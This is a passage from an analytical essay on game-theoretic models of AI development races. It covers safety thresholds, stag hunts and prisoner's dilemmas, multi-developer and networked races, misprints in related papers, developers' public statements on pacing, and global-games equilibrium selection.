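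The predictions come from a simulated population of 100 developers who copy one another's strategies, including some who are Safe only as long as their rival is. At s = 1.5, most of the population was Unsafe when p_r was 0.6, and most was Safe or conditionally Safe when p_r was 0.9. The difference may be less clear among people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play a version of the race at these two risk levels in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and found no significant difference in how often they chose Unsafe.

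The middle threshold, 1 − 1/(2s), divides the dilemma zone into two parts, each a different game. The table uses one value of p_r from each part, again with s = 1.5 and payoffs in units of B/W. R is always 0.5 and S is always 0.

| p_r | T | P | Zone | Game | Belief needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Innovation | Unsafe dominant, and better for both | None is enough |
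| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Dilemma | Stag hunt, Unsafe/Unsafe risk-dominant | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Compliance | Stag hunt, Safe/Safe risk-dominant | 18% |

At a speed of s = 1.5, the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and a stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.78. The prisoner's dilemma takes up three-quarters of the zone at any speed, because its width is 1/(2s) and the stag hunt's is 1/(6s).

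A regulator would treat the two parts differently. At p_r = 0.5, reassuring a developer about its rival has no effect, and only a change in the payoffs will help. At p_r = 0.7, a developer will choose Safe if it is more than 82% sure that its rival will too, so inspections that let each company see what the other is doing could be enough, even if no one is fined. "Risk-dominant" has Harsanyi and Selten's meaning only in this second part and in the compliance zone.

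Developers in the compliance zone may still both choose Unsafe. In the reduced table, S is 0 and P is above 0 unless disaster is certain, so Unsafe/Unsafe remains an equilibrium throughout the zone. With the small terms restored, Unsafe/Unsafe stops being an equilibrium only when p_r passes 0.99. At p_r = 0.9, two Unsafe developers each earn less than a sixth of what they would earn if both were Safe, but if either one switches to Safe alone, it loses the race and earns almost nothing.

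Developers who shift gradually towards whichever strategy earns more can get stuck on Unsafe. At p_r = 0.8, such an industry becomes entirely Safe only if at least 43% of it is Safe already. In the simulations, an industry that starts below that share can still become Safe, because developers occasionally try a different strategy and others sometimes copy them. If developers never did this, a regulator might still need to intervene in the compliance zone, though perhaps only once.

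### What the thresholds take for granted

The zones describe what is good for developers, because the paper measures social welfare by their average payoff, and p_r is the chance that a developer ruins itself, not the chance that it harms the public. At s = 1.5, a race in which each Unsafe developer has a 30% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone, where the paper advises against restraining it. Counting the losses of outsiders would lower the first threshold, so the dilemma zone would expand into part of the innovation zone. The other two thresholds would stay where they are, because no developer's own payoff would change.

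The innovation zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which suits a company that can start its next project as soon as it wins this one. A company that cares only about the total it wins gets the same B whether it finishes in 67 rounds or 99. For such a company, s drops out of the table and the thresholds become 0, 1/2 and 2/3. Safe/Safe then has a higher payoff than Unsafe/Unsafe whenever there is any risk, so the innovation zone disappears.

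A third assumption matters even more to whether the game is a stag hunt. When an Unsafe developer beats a Safe one and then suffers a disaster, the prize vanishes and the surviving Safe developer gets nothing. If the survivor instead collects the whole prize at its own speed, and disasters strike the two developers independently, S rises from 0 to p_r and P rises to (1 − p_r²)s/2, because an Unsafe developer can also outlast an Unsafe rival. At s = 1.5, Unsafe/Unsafe then stops being an equilibrium once p_r passes 0.54, but Safe/Safe doesn't become one until p_r reaches 0.67. The game is chicken between those values, and Safe is dominant above 0.67.

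With that one change, no value of p_r produces a stag hunt at any speed above 1. Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are never both equilibria, so risk dominance has no choice to make between them. Anyone applying the model to a real industry should therefore ask whether customers and investors would move to the careful runner-up if the leader collapsed. If they would, the published thresholds are the wrong ones to use.

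### More than two developers

Several companies usually compete at once, and Han and colleagues extend the model to races between N developers. If at least one of them is Unsafe, the Unsafe ones finish first and share the prize, and the Safe ones get none of it. If all are Safe, each gets B/N. For a large prize, Safe is risk-dominant in their sense when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

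The formula comes from an extended sum rule, which adds up what a developer earns from each strategy when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 of its rivals are Safe. In units of B/W, a Safe developer earns 1/N if all its rivals are Safe and nothing otherwise, so the total for Safe is 1/N. An Unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r)s divided by the number of Unsafe developers, which ranges from N down to 1, so the total for Unsafe is (1 − p_r)s · H_N. Safe has the larger total when p_r is above the threshold. For two developers, H_N is 3/2 and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(3s).

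A similar comparison shows when Safe development by everyone is an equilibrium. A developer that switches alone goes from 1/N to (1 − p_r)s, so p_r has to be above 1 − 1/(Ns). At s = 1.5 the thresholds are:

| Developers in the race | All-Safe is an equilibrium above | Safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The point at which all-Safe gives a higher payoff than all-Unsafe stays at 0.33, because adding developers divides both payoffs by the same number. The dilemma zone therefore grows as N rises, and the compliance zone shrinks towards zero.

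More rivals make Safe less attractive in two ways. Each Safe developer's share of the prize gets smaller, while a lone Unsafe developer still takes all of it. A single Unsafe rival also leaves a Safe developer with nothing, and a larger group is more likely to include one. When p_r = 0.9, a developer facing one rival does better with Safe if it thinks that rival is more than 18% likely to choose Safe. Against four rivals who decide independently, it has to think each of them is more than 87% likely to choose Safe.

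As in the stag hunt for n players, the exact threshold depends on the version of risk dominance. The extended sum rule treats every possible number of Safe rivals as equally likely. If each rival flips its own coin instead, four Safe rivals are much less likely than two, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/((2^N − 1)s). The two versions agree for two developers, but with five the second gives 0.98 instead of 0.94. (N is the number of developers in one race, not the size of the population that copies one another. A population of 100 that races in pairs has N = 2.)

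### Disasters that also hit rivals

In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also try a version in which it costs a Safe rival some fraction of its payoff, anywhere from none to all. For a large prize, none of the thresholds change. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival has already lost the race, so it has almost nothing left for the disaster to destroy. In the example S is 0.6, compared with 51 for Safe/Safe, and lowering it to zero makes no visible difference. (In very long races, where revenue matters more than the prize, sharing the damage makes Unsafe more common.)

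We can infer little from that result about catastrophes that harm everyone, because even the version with shared damage doesn't let two Unsafe developers hurt each other. If a disaster at either one wiped out both, and the two risks were independent, P would fall to (1 − p_r)²s/2. At s = 1.5, Safe/Safe would have a higher payoff than Unsafe/Unsafe above a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.33, and would become risk-dominant above 0.71 instead of 0.78. It would still become an equilibrium at 0.67, since a lone Unsafe developer runs the same risk as before. Sharing the damage this way makes Safe risk-dominant at slightly lower risks, but its main effect is to widen the range of risks at which developers choose Unsafe even though they would be better off if both chose Safe.

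Shared catastrophe is also a weak deterrent in newer models that start from it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players decide when to deploy an advanced system, and a failure costs each of them the same amount, whoever deployed it. That cost cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting the rival do so, so making the catastrophe worse does not make either player more willing to wait. In Han and colleagues' model, the disaster can deter a developer because being Safe avoids it.

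*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms whose capabilities may run ahead of what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk grows the further ahead they get. There is still an equilibrium in which the firms race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop their systems.

### Unequal networks

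The thresholds also assume that any developer can race against, and copy, any other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places developers on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the zones' boundaries hardly change. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a small number of hubs have very many, Unsafe development becomes less common across much of the dilemma zone but does not disappear.

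The improvement is largest where the risk is fairly high. In simulations at s = 1.5, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs clearly led other developers in moving to Safe at p_r = 0.65 and 0.78. The network did not help at the low-risk end of the dilemma zone. Networks with many triangles, in which a developer's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, had less Unsafe development than those with few.

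The effect depends on how these simulations measure a developer's success, which is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A hub with fifty neighbours can therefore earn far more than a developer with two, and its neighbours copy it. Dividing each developer's total by its number of neighbours returned the results to roughly what they were on a grid. Adding up the payoffs makes sense if each connection is a separate market with its own prize, but less so if a few large companies all compete for the same prize. Those companies are also closer to the fully connected case, where the original thresholds apply.

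Hubs may still be useful to a regulator. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers permanently Safe, starting with the largest hubs, Safe development in the dilemma zone became much more common in the rest of the network. In a fully connected population, making 10% of developers permanently Safe had very little effect on the others.

### Misprints in later papers

Some papers that reuse these thresholds reverse the inequalities. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a preprint on paying private regulators to inspect AI companies, uses p for the probability that *no* disaster happens, so p = 1 − p_r. It gives p > 1/(3s) as the condition for Safe to be risk-dominant and p > 1/s as the condition for Safe to be collectively better. The correct conditions are p < 1/(3s) and p < 1/s. The journal version (Bova, 2024) repeats both errors.

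At s = 1.5, the printed condition makes Safe risk-dominant whenever the risk of disaster is *below* 78%, but the surrounding text correctly says that high risk favours Safe. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), a short overview of this research, gives the dilemma zone correctly as 1 − 1/s < p_r < 1 − 1/(3s).

Both versions of *Both Eyes Open* also mistakenly omit the factor s from the payoff table's entry for an Unsafe company with a Safe rival, although the text explains that an Unsafe winner finishes in W/s rounds. Applying the sum rule to the table as printed would give a threshold of 0.71 at s = 1.5 instead of 0.78.

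Cimpeanu and colleagues state the large-prize thresholds correctly but reverse the inequalities for very long races. Setting the risk of disaster to zero is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake. Skipping precautions is then faster, cheaper and free of danger, so any condition that still favours Safe must be backwards.

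## Which game do AI developers face?

Risk dominance can select between Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe only if both are equilibria. Anyone who applies it to AI developers is therefore claiming that greed is negative and fear is positive, and both claims are disputed. Modest changes in the assumptions can put the same two developers in any of the four kinds of game.

Most work on this question is about whether to build a powerful system, or how fast, with little on particular precautions. In this section, Safe means holding back (waiting, pausing or slowing down) and Unsafe means pressing ahead.

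### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Many people describe AI development as an arms race that nobody can safely leave. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this view before arguing against it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the racing view, whoever controls AGI first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

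Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in three steps until the game is a stag hunt.

| Assumption | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race endangers the winner too | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On the border |
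| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Stag hunt |

P falls because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, and technical work to align AI (make it act as its developers intend) addresses only one of them. An aligned system could still help a small group seize power, or provoke a rival state into a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability.

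T falls because a lead may be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that trains it, and a slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. The lower T makes greed exactly zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as holding back against a rival that holds back and better against one that races.

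The stag hunt therefore depends on the last step, which raises R from 3 to 5. The extra 2 stands for what countries could gain by working together, for instance on safety research and ways to verify agreements. A sceptic can object that this assumes much of the cooperation the game is supposed to explain. But the second step is arguably too cautious, because it lowers the payoff only when both sides race, and a developer racing alone could also cause a catastrophe. Lowering T to reflect that risk would make greed negative without changing R.

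In the final table Safe/Safe is risk-dominant, since R + S is 5 and T + P is 4. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful. If R were 3.5, the order would be the same but Unsafe/Unsafe would be risk-dominant. A ranking of the outcomes can therefore show that a game is a stag hunt, but not which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

### How the probability of doom changes the game

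To compare the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, suppose two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one does, the system escapes control with probability p, and both get −d. If it stays under control, the builder gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

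| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 0 | S = −(1 − p) − pd |
| **Build** | T = (1 − p) − pd | P = −pd |

Fear is 1 − p, which is positive unless doom is certain. Greed is (1 − p) − pd, which is negative when p is above 1/(1 + d). The game therefore becomes a stag hunt above p = 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A developer that thinks doom is unlikely can still prefer to hold back along with its rival if it thinks doom is much worse than winning is good.

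This is a strong reply to the claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma, but it shows only that mutual restraint is an equilibrium. By the sum rule, restraint is risk-dominant when p is above 2/(2 + d), which is about 18% when d is 9.

| p (with d = 9) | Greed | Fear | Game | Belief needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0.88 | Stag hunt, Unsafe/Unsafe risk-dominant | 81% |
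| 30% | −2.00 | 0.70 | Stag hunt, Safe/Safe risk-dominant | 26% |

At 12%, an agreement to hold back would need no penalties if each side were 81% confident that the other would hold back too, but that is a lot of confidence to have in a geopolitical rival.

The loser's payoff enters neither R nor T, so it doesn't affect where the stag hunt begins, but it has a large effect on where restraint becomes risk-dominant. If losing to the rival were as bad as doom, the stag hunt would still begin at 10%, but restraint would become risk-dominant only at 40%. Someone who regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still expect a race.

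The other kinds of game appear when two further assumptions change. One is that a developer loses something if a rival wins. A developer might instead expect to share in the benefits of a rival's well-behaved AI, and so lose nothing by coming second. The other is that only the first system matters. If every system carries its own independent risk of doom, a second builder adds to the danger. The table again uses d = 9.

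| Cost of losing | Which systems can cause doom | The game as p rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first | Prisoner's dilemma, then stag hunt above 10% |
| 0 | The first | Unsafe dominant, then stag hunt above 10% |
| 1 | Every one | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt from 10% to 11%, then Safe dominant |
| 0 | Every one | Unsafe dominant, chicken from 5% to 10%, then Safe dominant |

In the second row, both developers are better off racing than holding back when p is below about 5%, so there is no dilemma at those risks. The last row is Chicken because each developer wants exactly one system to exist and prefers it to be its own. If the rival is already building, a second system adds more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

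When every system is dangerous, the game is a stag hunt only under a very narrow range of conditions, if any, so risk dominance almost never matters. This result assumes that the systems fail independently. Developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes. If they do, a second system adds little risk, and the first two rows are more accurate.

### When the rival is going to deploy anyway

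In the doom model, a bad enough catastrophe can deter developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out and deters nobody, although the payoffs are fairly similar. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 1,000 if it fails. The player who deploys first expects 80 − 10 − 200 = −130. The one who follows gets no prize and expects −200. Each player tries to go first because the expected loss is smaller.

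With these figures, going first beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, however large the loss from a disaster. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize is worth more than 262.5. The paper calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. A larger loss from a disaster widens this region.

The comparison that triggers deployment leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. Suppose this outcome is worth 0 to each player, and if both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who goes first and only that player bears the cost.

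| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −200 |
| **Deploy** | −130 | −165 |

This is a stag hunt. On these assumptions, the suicide region is exactly the range of prizes for which greed is negative and fear is positive. Fear is 35 however large the loss from a disaster is, but greed depends on that loss. If the loss is 400, a player has to be 78% sure that its rival will wait before waiting is the better choice. If the loss is 1,000, the player has to be only 21% sure, so waiting is risk-dominant.

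The disagreement is therefore about whether to treat a rival's deployment as given or as a choice. *Strategic Preemption* treats it as given because it concerns a race already under way. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and a large enough risk of misalignment turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the assumption that a rival is certain to race, and argue that racing can persuade a rival to start. They take no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race.

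*Strategic Preemption* also considers developers who each believe they are the more careful one. If both players put their own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 70%, their expected payoff from following drops to −300, and fear rises from 35 to 85. A player then needs to be 40% sure of its rival instead of 21%. Unlike the basic loss from a disaster, this effect grows with the stakes, so the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason not to let someone else go first.

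### When firms can see and respond to each other

In a one-shot game, a developer that speeds ahead alone keeps its advantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If one firm speeds up, its rival soon does too, so breaking away is much less tempting. Mutual restraint here means *pacing*, or developing no faster than safety research advances.

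The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which measures how dangerous racing is if it begins when capabilities have just caught up with safety. The cut-offs depend on three other quantities: the rate α at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, the rate β at which its rival's progress lowers them, and the speed g of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not. Both firms would earn more by racing together than by pacing together. If they also discount future profits steeply enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start level with each other and with safety.
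- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both equilibria exist. For each unit of current profit, mutual pacing is worth 0.40 and mutual racing 0.345. If a leader's rival never stops racing, the leader gets 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it does slightly better to keep racing.

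These results assume that each firm can see what the other has built, but AI companies use models internally before releasing them. When the paper adds a fixed delay before new capabilities become public, a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

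The paper doesn't cover which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but a two-strategy version of its game gives a rough answer. In this version, each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees its rival racing. A doubling time is the time a racing firm needs to double its profit while its rival stands still. With the same profit figures, the paper's discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual pacing is an equilibrium if the delay is shorter than about 1.8 doubling times. It is risk-dominant only if the delay is shorter than about 0.4 doubling times. Firms may therefore be open enough for mutual pacing to be an equilibrium but far from open enough for it to be risk-dominant.

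### What developers have said and done

We can't determine from models which of these assumptions is right, so we look to the developers themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop alone.

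This is good evidence that insiders think fear is positive. It doesn't distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games fear is positive and everyone would rather slow down together than race. The games differ in greed, which determines whether a developer would still race if it knew that its rivals had slowed down. Employees may also value the outcomes differently from the companies they work for.

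Conditional safety policies are more relevant evidence of which game developers face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. A player in a coordination game would also keep safeguards while rivals kept theirs and loosen them when a rival did not. But the provisions spell out only the loosening. Greed could still lead a company to break its promise to keep costly safeguards while its rivals kept theirs.

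*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. A company that means this does not much mind losing to a careful rival, so its fear is lower than the racing view supposes. OpenAI would still have to judge that the rival met that description.

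*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates the parts of a slowdown that one company can carry out alone from those that require others. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei left limits on the speed of development to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which suggests that he expected a company that slowed down alone to lose some.

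The heads of three competitors responded within days. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that pacing is needed and promising the same access for evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that the companies were still raising money to build more capable systems. We would expect developers to keep investing if they faced a prisoner's dilemma, but also if they faced a stag hunt and did not yet trust one another.

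In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had slowed down in November without waiting for its rivals, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four new models since mid-October. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

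Taken at face value, Anthropic chose Safe by delaying its training while a rival pressed ahead, which a developer with positive fear would not do if it cared only about this one choice. But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October and said it was to protect the model from theft. A company has reason to prevent theft whatever its rivals do. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have begun. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although index fund purchases make that hard to interpret.

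Amodei also wants Congress to impose rules on every leading developer, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor. In a pure stag hunt, reliable information about rivals could be enough to get developers to slow down. Compulsory rules are more useful if some developer would break away even from a group that had slowed down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the rules because a single company that failed to comply could put the public at risk. This is compatible with most companies having negative greed and one having positive greed, which a symmetric payoff table cannot represent.

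Which game developers face can also depend on what counts as Safe. Amodei supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. This is equivalent to asking whether R is greater than P when Safe means a complete stop. If Amodei's answer is no, then by his valuation a full pause is not the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, though a slowdown might be.

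The lack of a joint slowdown so far is also weak evidence about which game developers face. Felstead explains that US antitrust law may deter companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce, even for the sake of safety. Companies might therefore be afraid to sign such an agreement even if they would willingly keep it.

### Why promises to cooperate prove little

Aumann's doubt about the value of talk would apply even to a clear promise to slow down if others do. His 1990 example is a stag hunt with R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7. Suppose one player announces that it will play Safe. If the other believes this and also plays Safe, the first player gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise seems credible.

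But suppose the first player doesn't trust the other and has already decided on Unsafe. It gets 8 if the other plays Safe and only 7 otherwise, so it too wants the other to play Safe, and it makes the same announcement. Since both kinds of player would say the same thing, the announcement is no evidence of what the speaker plans to do, though it may still help by drawing attention to the better equilibrium.

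The argument applies whenever T is greater than P, that is, whenever an Unsafe player is better off if its rival is Safe. This is true of the AI games described here, but not of Skyrms's stag hunt, where a hare hunter gets 3 regardless and has no reason to mislead anyone. In the doom model, T exceeds P by 1 − p, because a developer that builds alone is sure to finish first. Public calls for a joint slowdown are therefore weak evidence of what the callers themselves would do.

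Actions that would hurt a developer planning to race are more informative. One good example is giving outside evaluators free access, because they could report a secret acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

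## Developers who are slightly unsure of the risks

In a stag hunt, both outcomes are possible partly because each developer knows the payoffs exactly, knows that its rival knows them, and so on. Morris and Shin argue in *Global Games* (2000) that economists made this assumption to keep their models simple, and that it causes much of the indeterminacy. If developers instead see the payoffs with small private errors, their own reasoning can rule out one of the two outcomes, leaving the risk-dominant one.

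A *global game* is a game whose payoffs depend on an unknown quantity that each player estimates privately. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in games with two players and two strategies, players who keep discarding dominated strategies end up making the risk-dominant choice as the errors in these estimates shrink to zero. According to Morris and Shin, this also holds for unequal payoffs and for almost any distribution of the errors. The argument suits a market with a few well-informed developers who think carefully about one another.

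### Reasoning inward from both ends

In the two-developer race with s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and the other example values, R is 51, S is 0.6, T is 152.4 × (1 − p_r) and P is 77 × (1 − p_r), where p_r is the probability of disaster. If both developers knew p_r, there would be three cases.

| Probability of disaster | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 0.665 | Unsafe dominant |
| 0.665 to 0.992 | Stag hunt |
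| Above 0.992 | Safe dominant |

Now suppose each developer has only its own estimate of p_r, which is off by up to two percentage points in either direction. The errors are independent, and before getting their estimates, the developers considered every level of risk equally likely.

1. A developer with an estimate below 0.665 goes Unsafe, because Unsafe pays more whatever its rival does.
2. A developer with an estimate of 0.67 would go Safe only if it were 97% sure that its rival would too. But there is a 39% chance that the rival's estimate is below 0.665, in which case the rival goes Unsafe. So this developer goes Unsafe as well, and so does any developer with an estimate up to about 0.69.
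3. Each developer can work this out about the other, so an estimate below 0.69 now means Unsafe. Repeating the argument moves the boundary to 0.70, then 0.71, then 0.72. The steps get smaller and the boundary never passes 0.773.
4. The same reasoning runs downwards from the top. A developer with an estimate above 0.992 goes Safe. One with an estimate of 0.98 needs only a 2% chance that its rival is Safe, so a small chance that the rival's estimate is in the top region is enough. Repetition brings this boundary down to 0.773 too.

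Both developers therefore switch from Unsafe to Safe at almost the same risk, which is above 0.67, where Safe/Safe first becomes an equilibrium. Between the two values, neither would regret choosing Safe if the other did too, but each chooses Unsafe because the other might have seen a risk estimate that leads it to do so.

### Why the cutoff is the risk-dominant one

The two boundaries meet where a developer is indifferent. Consider one whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff. Its rival's estimate differs from its own only because their errors differ, and the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The developer therefore thinks its rival is equally likely to be above the cutoff, and Safe, or below it, and Unsafe. Against such a rival, Safe and Unsafe earn the same when

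R + S = T + P

This is the sum rule with an equals sign. Here it becomes 51.6 = 229.4 × (1 − p_r), which gives p_r = 0.775, or the 0.78 given earlier after rounding.

(With errors of up to two points the cutoff is 0.773, and with errors of up to ten points it is 0.764. It is slightly lower because a rival that goes Safe has probably seen a high estimate, which is itself a sign of danger. The difference disappears as the errors shrink.)

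This answers Gold and Colman's objection to assuming that a rival is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, because a global game doesn't require that assumption. Only a developer at the cutoff believes the two are equally likely, and that belief follows from how the estimates arise. A developer well above the cutoff is nearly certain that its rival will choose Safe.

Developers don't have to follow the whole chain of reasoning either. Morris and Shin note that they can reach the same choice simply by estimating the risk, treating the rival as equally likely to choose safe or unsafe development, and picking the option with the higher expected payoff.

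The argument depends on a lack of *common knowledge*, meaning facts that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose the errors are at most half a percentage point and both developers estimate the risk at 0.74. Each knows that Safe/Safe is an equilibrium, and each knows that the other knows. But A might suspect that B's estimate is a point lower than A's own, and that B in turn suspects A's is a point lower still. After eight such steps, the suspected estimate is below 0.665. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson describe this as a "remote influence" of the regions where one choice is dominant.

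In larger races, if the errors all have the same distribution, a developer at the cutoff thinks its estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the N estimates, so it considers every number of Safe rivals equally likely. The extended sum rule makes the same assumption. But the elimination argument is less secure in these races, because Safe does not become steadily more attractive as more rivals choose it. One extra Safe rival does not help a Safe developer if another rival is still Unsafe.

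### Is there a risk at which Safe is dominant?

Step 4 requires a level of risk at which a developer would be Safe even against an Unsafe rival. In the race, such levels exist only because of the small terms in the payoff table. A Safe loser still earns 1.6 in revenue each round and pays 1 for precautions, and the remaining 0.6 exceeds 77 × (1 − p_r) when p_r is above 0.992.

The argument depends on this narrow region. It vanishes if precautions cost 1.6 or more per round, and a prize ten times as large shrinks it from 0.8 percentage points to 0.08. Developers must also be able to distinguish a risk of 99.5% from one of 98%, so the errors in their estimates near the top of the scale must be well under a percentage point.

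The argument supports the prediction of Unsafe below 0.78 better than the prediction of Safe above it, because only the second prediction needs this region. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) extends the method so that it needs only one region of dominance. If the race had only the region where Unsafe is dominant, steps 1 to 3 would still rule out Safe below the cutoff. But nothing would rule out Unsafe above it, since two developers who always went Unsafe would each be making the best reply to the other.

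A slightly more generous assumption fixes this. Suppose the surviving developer has a 10% chance of taking over the whole prize when an Unsafe winner collapses. Ignoring the small terms, Safe is then dominant above a risk of 0.89, and the cutoff moves to about 0.75.

### When developers share information

So far, the developers have had only private estimates. Suppose both have also read a published risk assessment. Each developer now combines this assessment with its private estimate, and it knows that its rival has read the assessment too.

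A published estimate can bring back both equilibria. Suppose it is 0.85, and that the published and private estimates each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.02. In one equilibrium, developers go Safe unless their combined estimate is below about 0.67. In the other, they go Unsafe unless it is above about 0.99. Nearly all estimates fall between those values, so developers almost always play Safe/Safe in the first equilibrium and Unsafe/Unsafe in the second.

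A developer at the cutoff no longer believes that its rival is equally likely to be above or below it. A developer whose combined estimate is 0.80 knows that its private figure must have been unusually low, so it expects its rival's estimate to be closer to 0.85 and probably above any cutoff near 0.80. A developer whose combined estimate is 0.90 expects its rival's estimate to be lower than its own. Low and high cutoffs can therefore both be self-sustaining.

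Morris and Shin worked out how precise private information has to be to prevent this. In their example, a player who invests gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if not, while a player who doesn't invest gets 0. With σ as the typical private error and τ as the typical public error, there is a single equilibrium for every public signal if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

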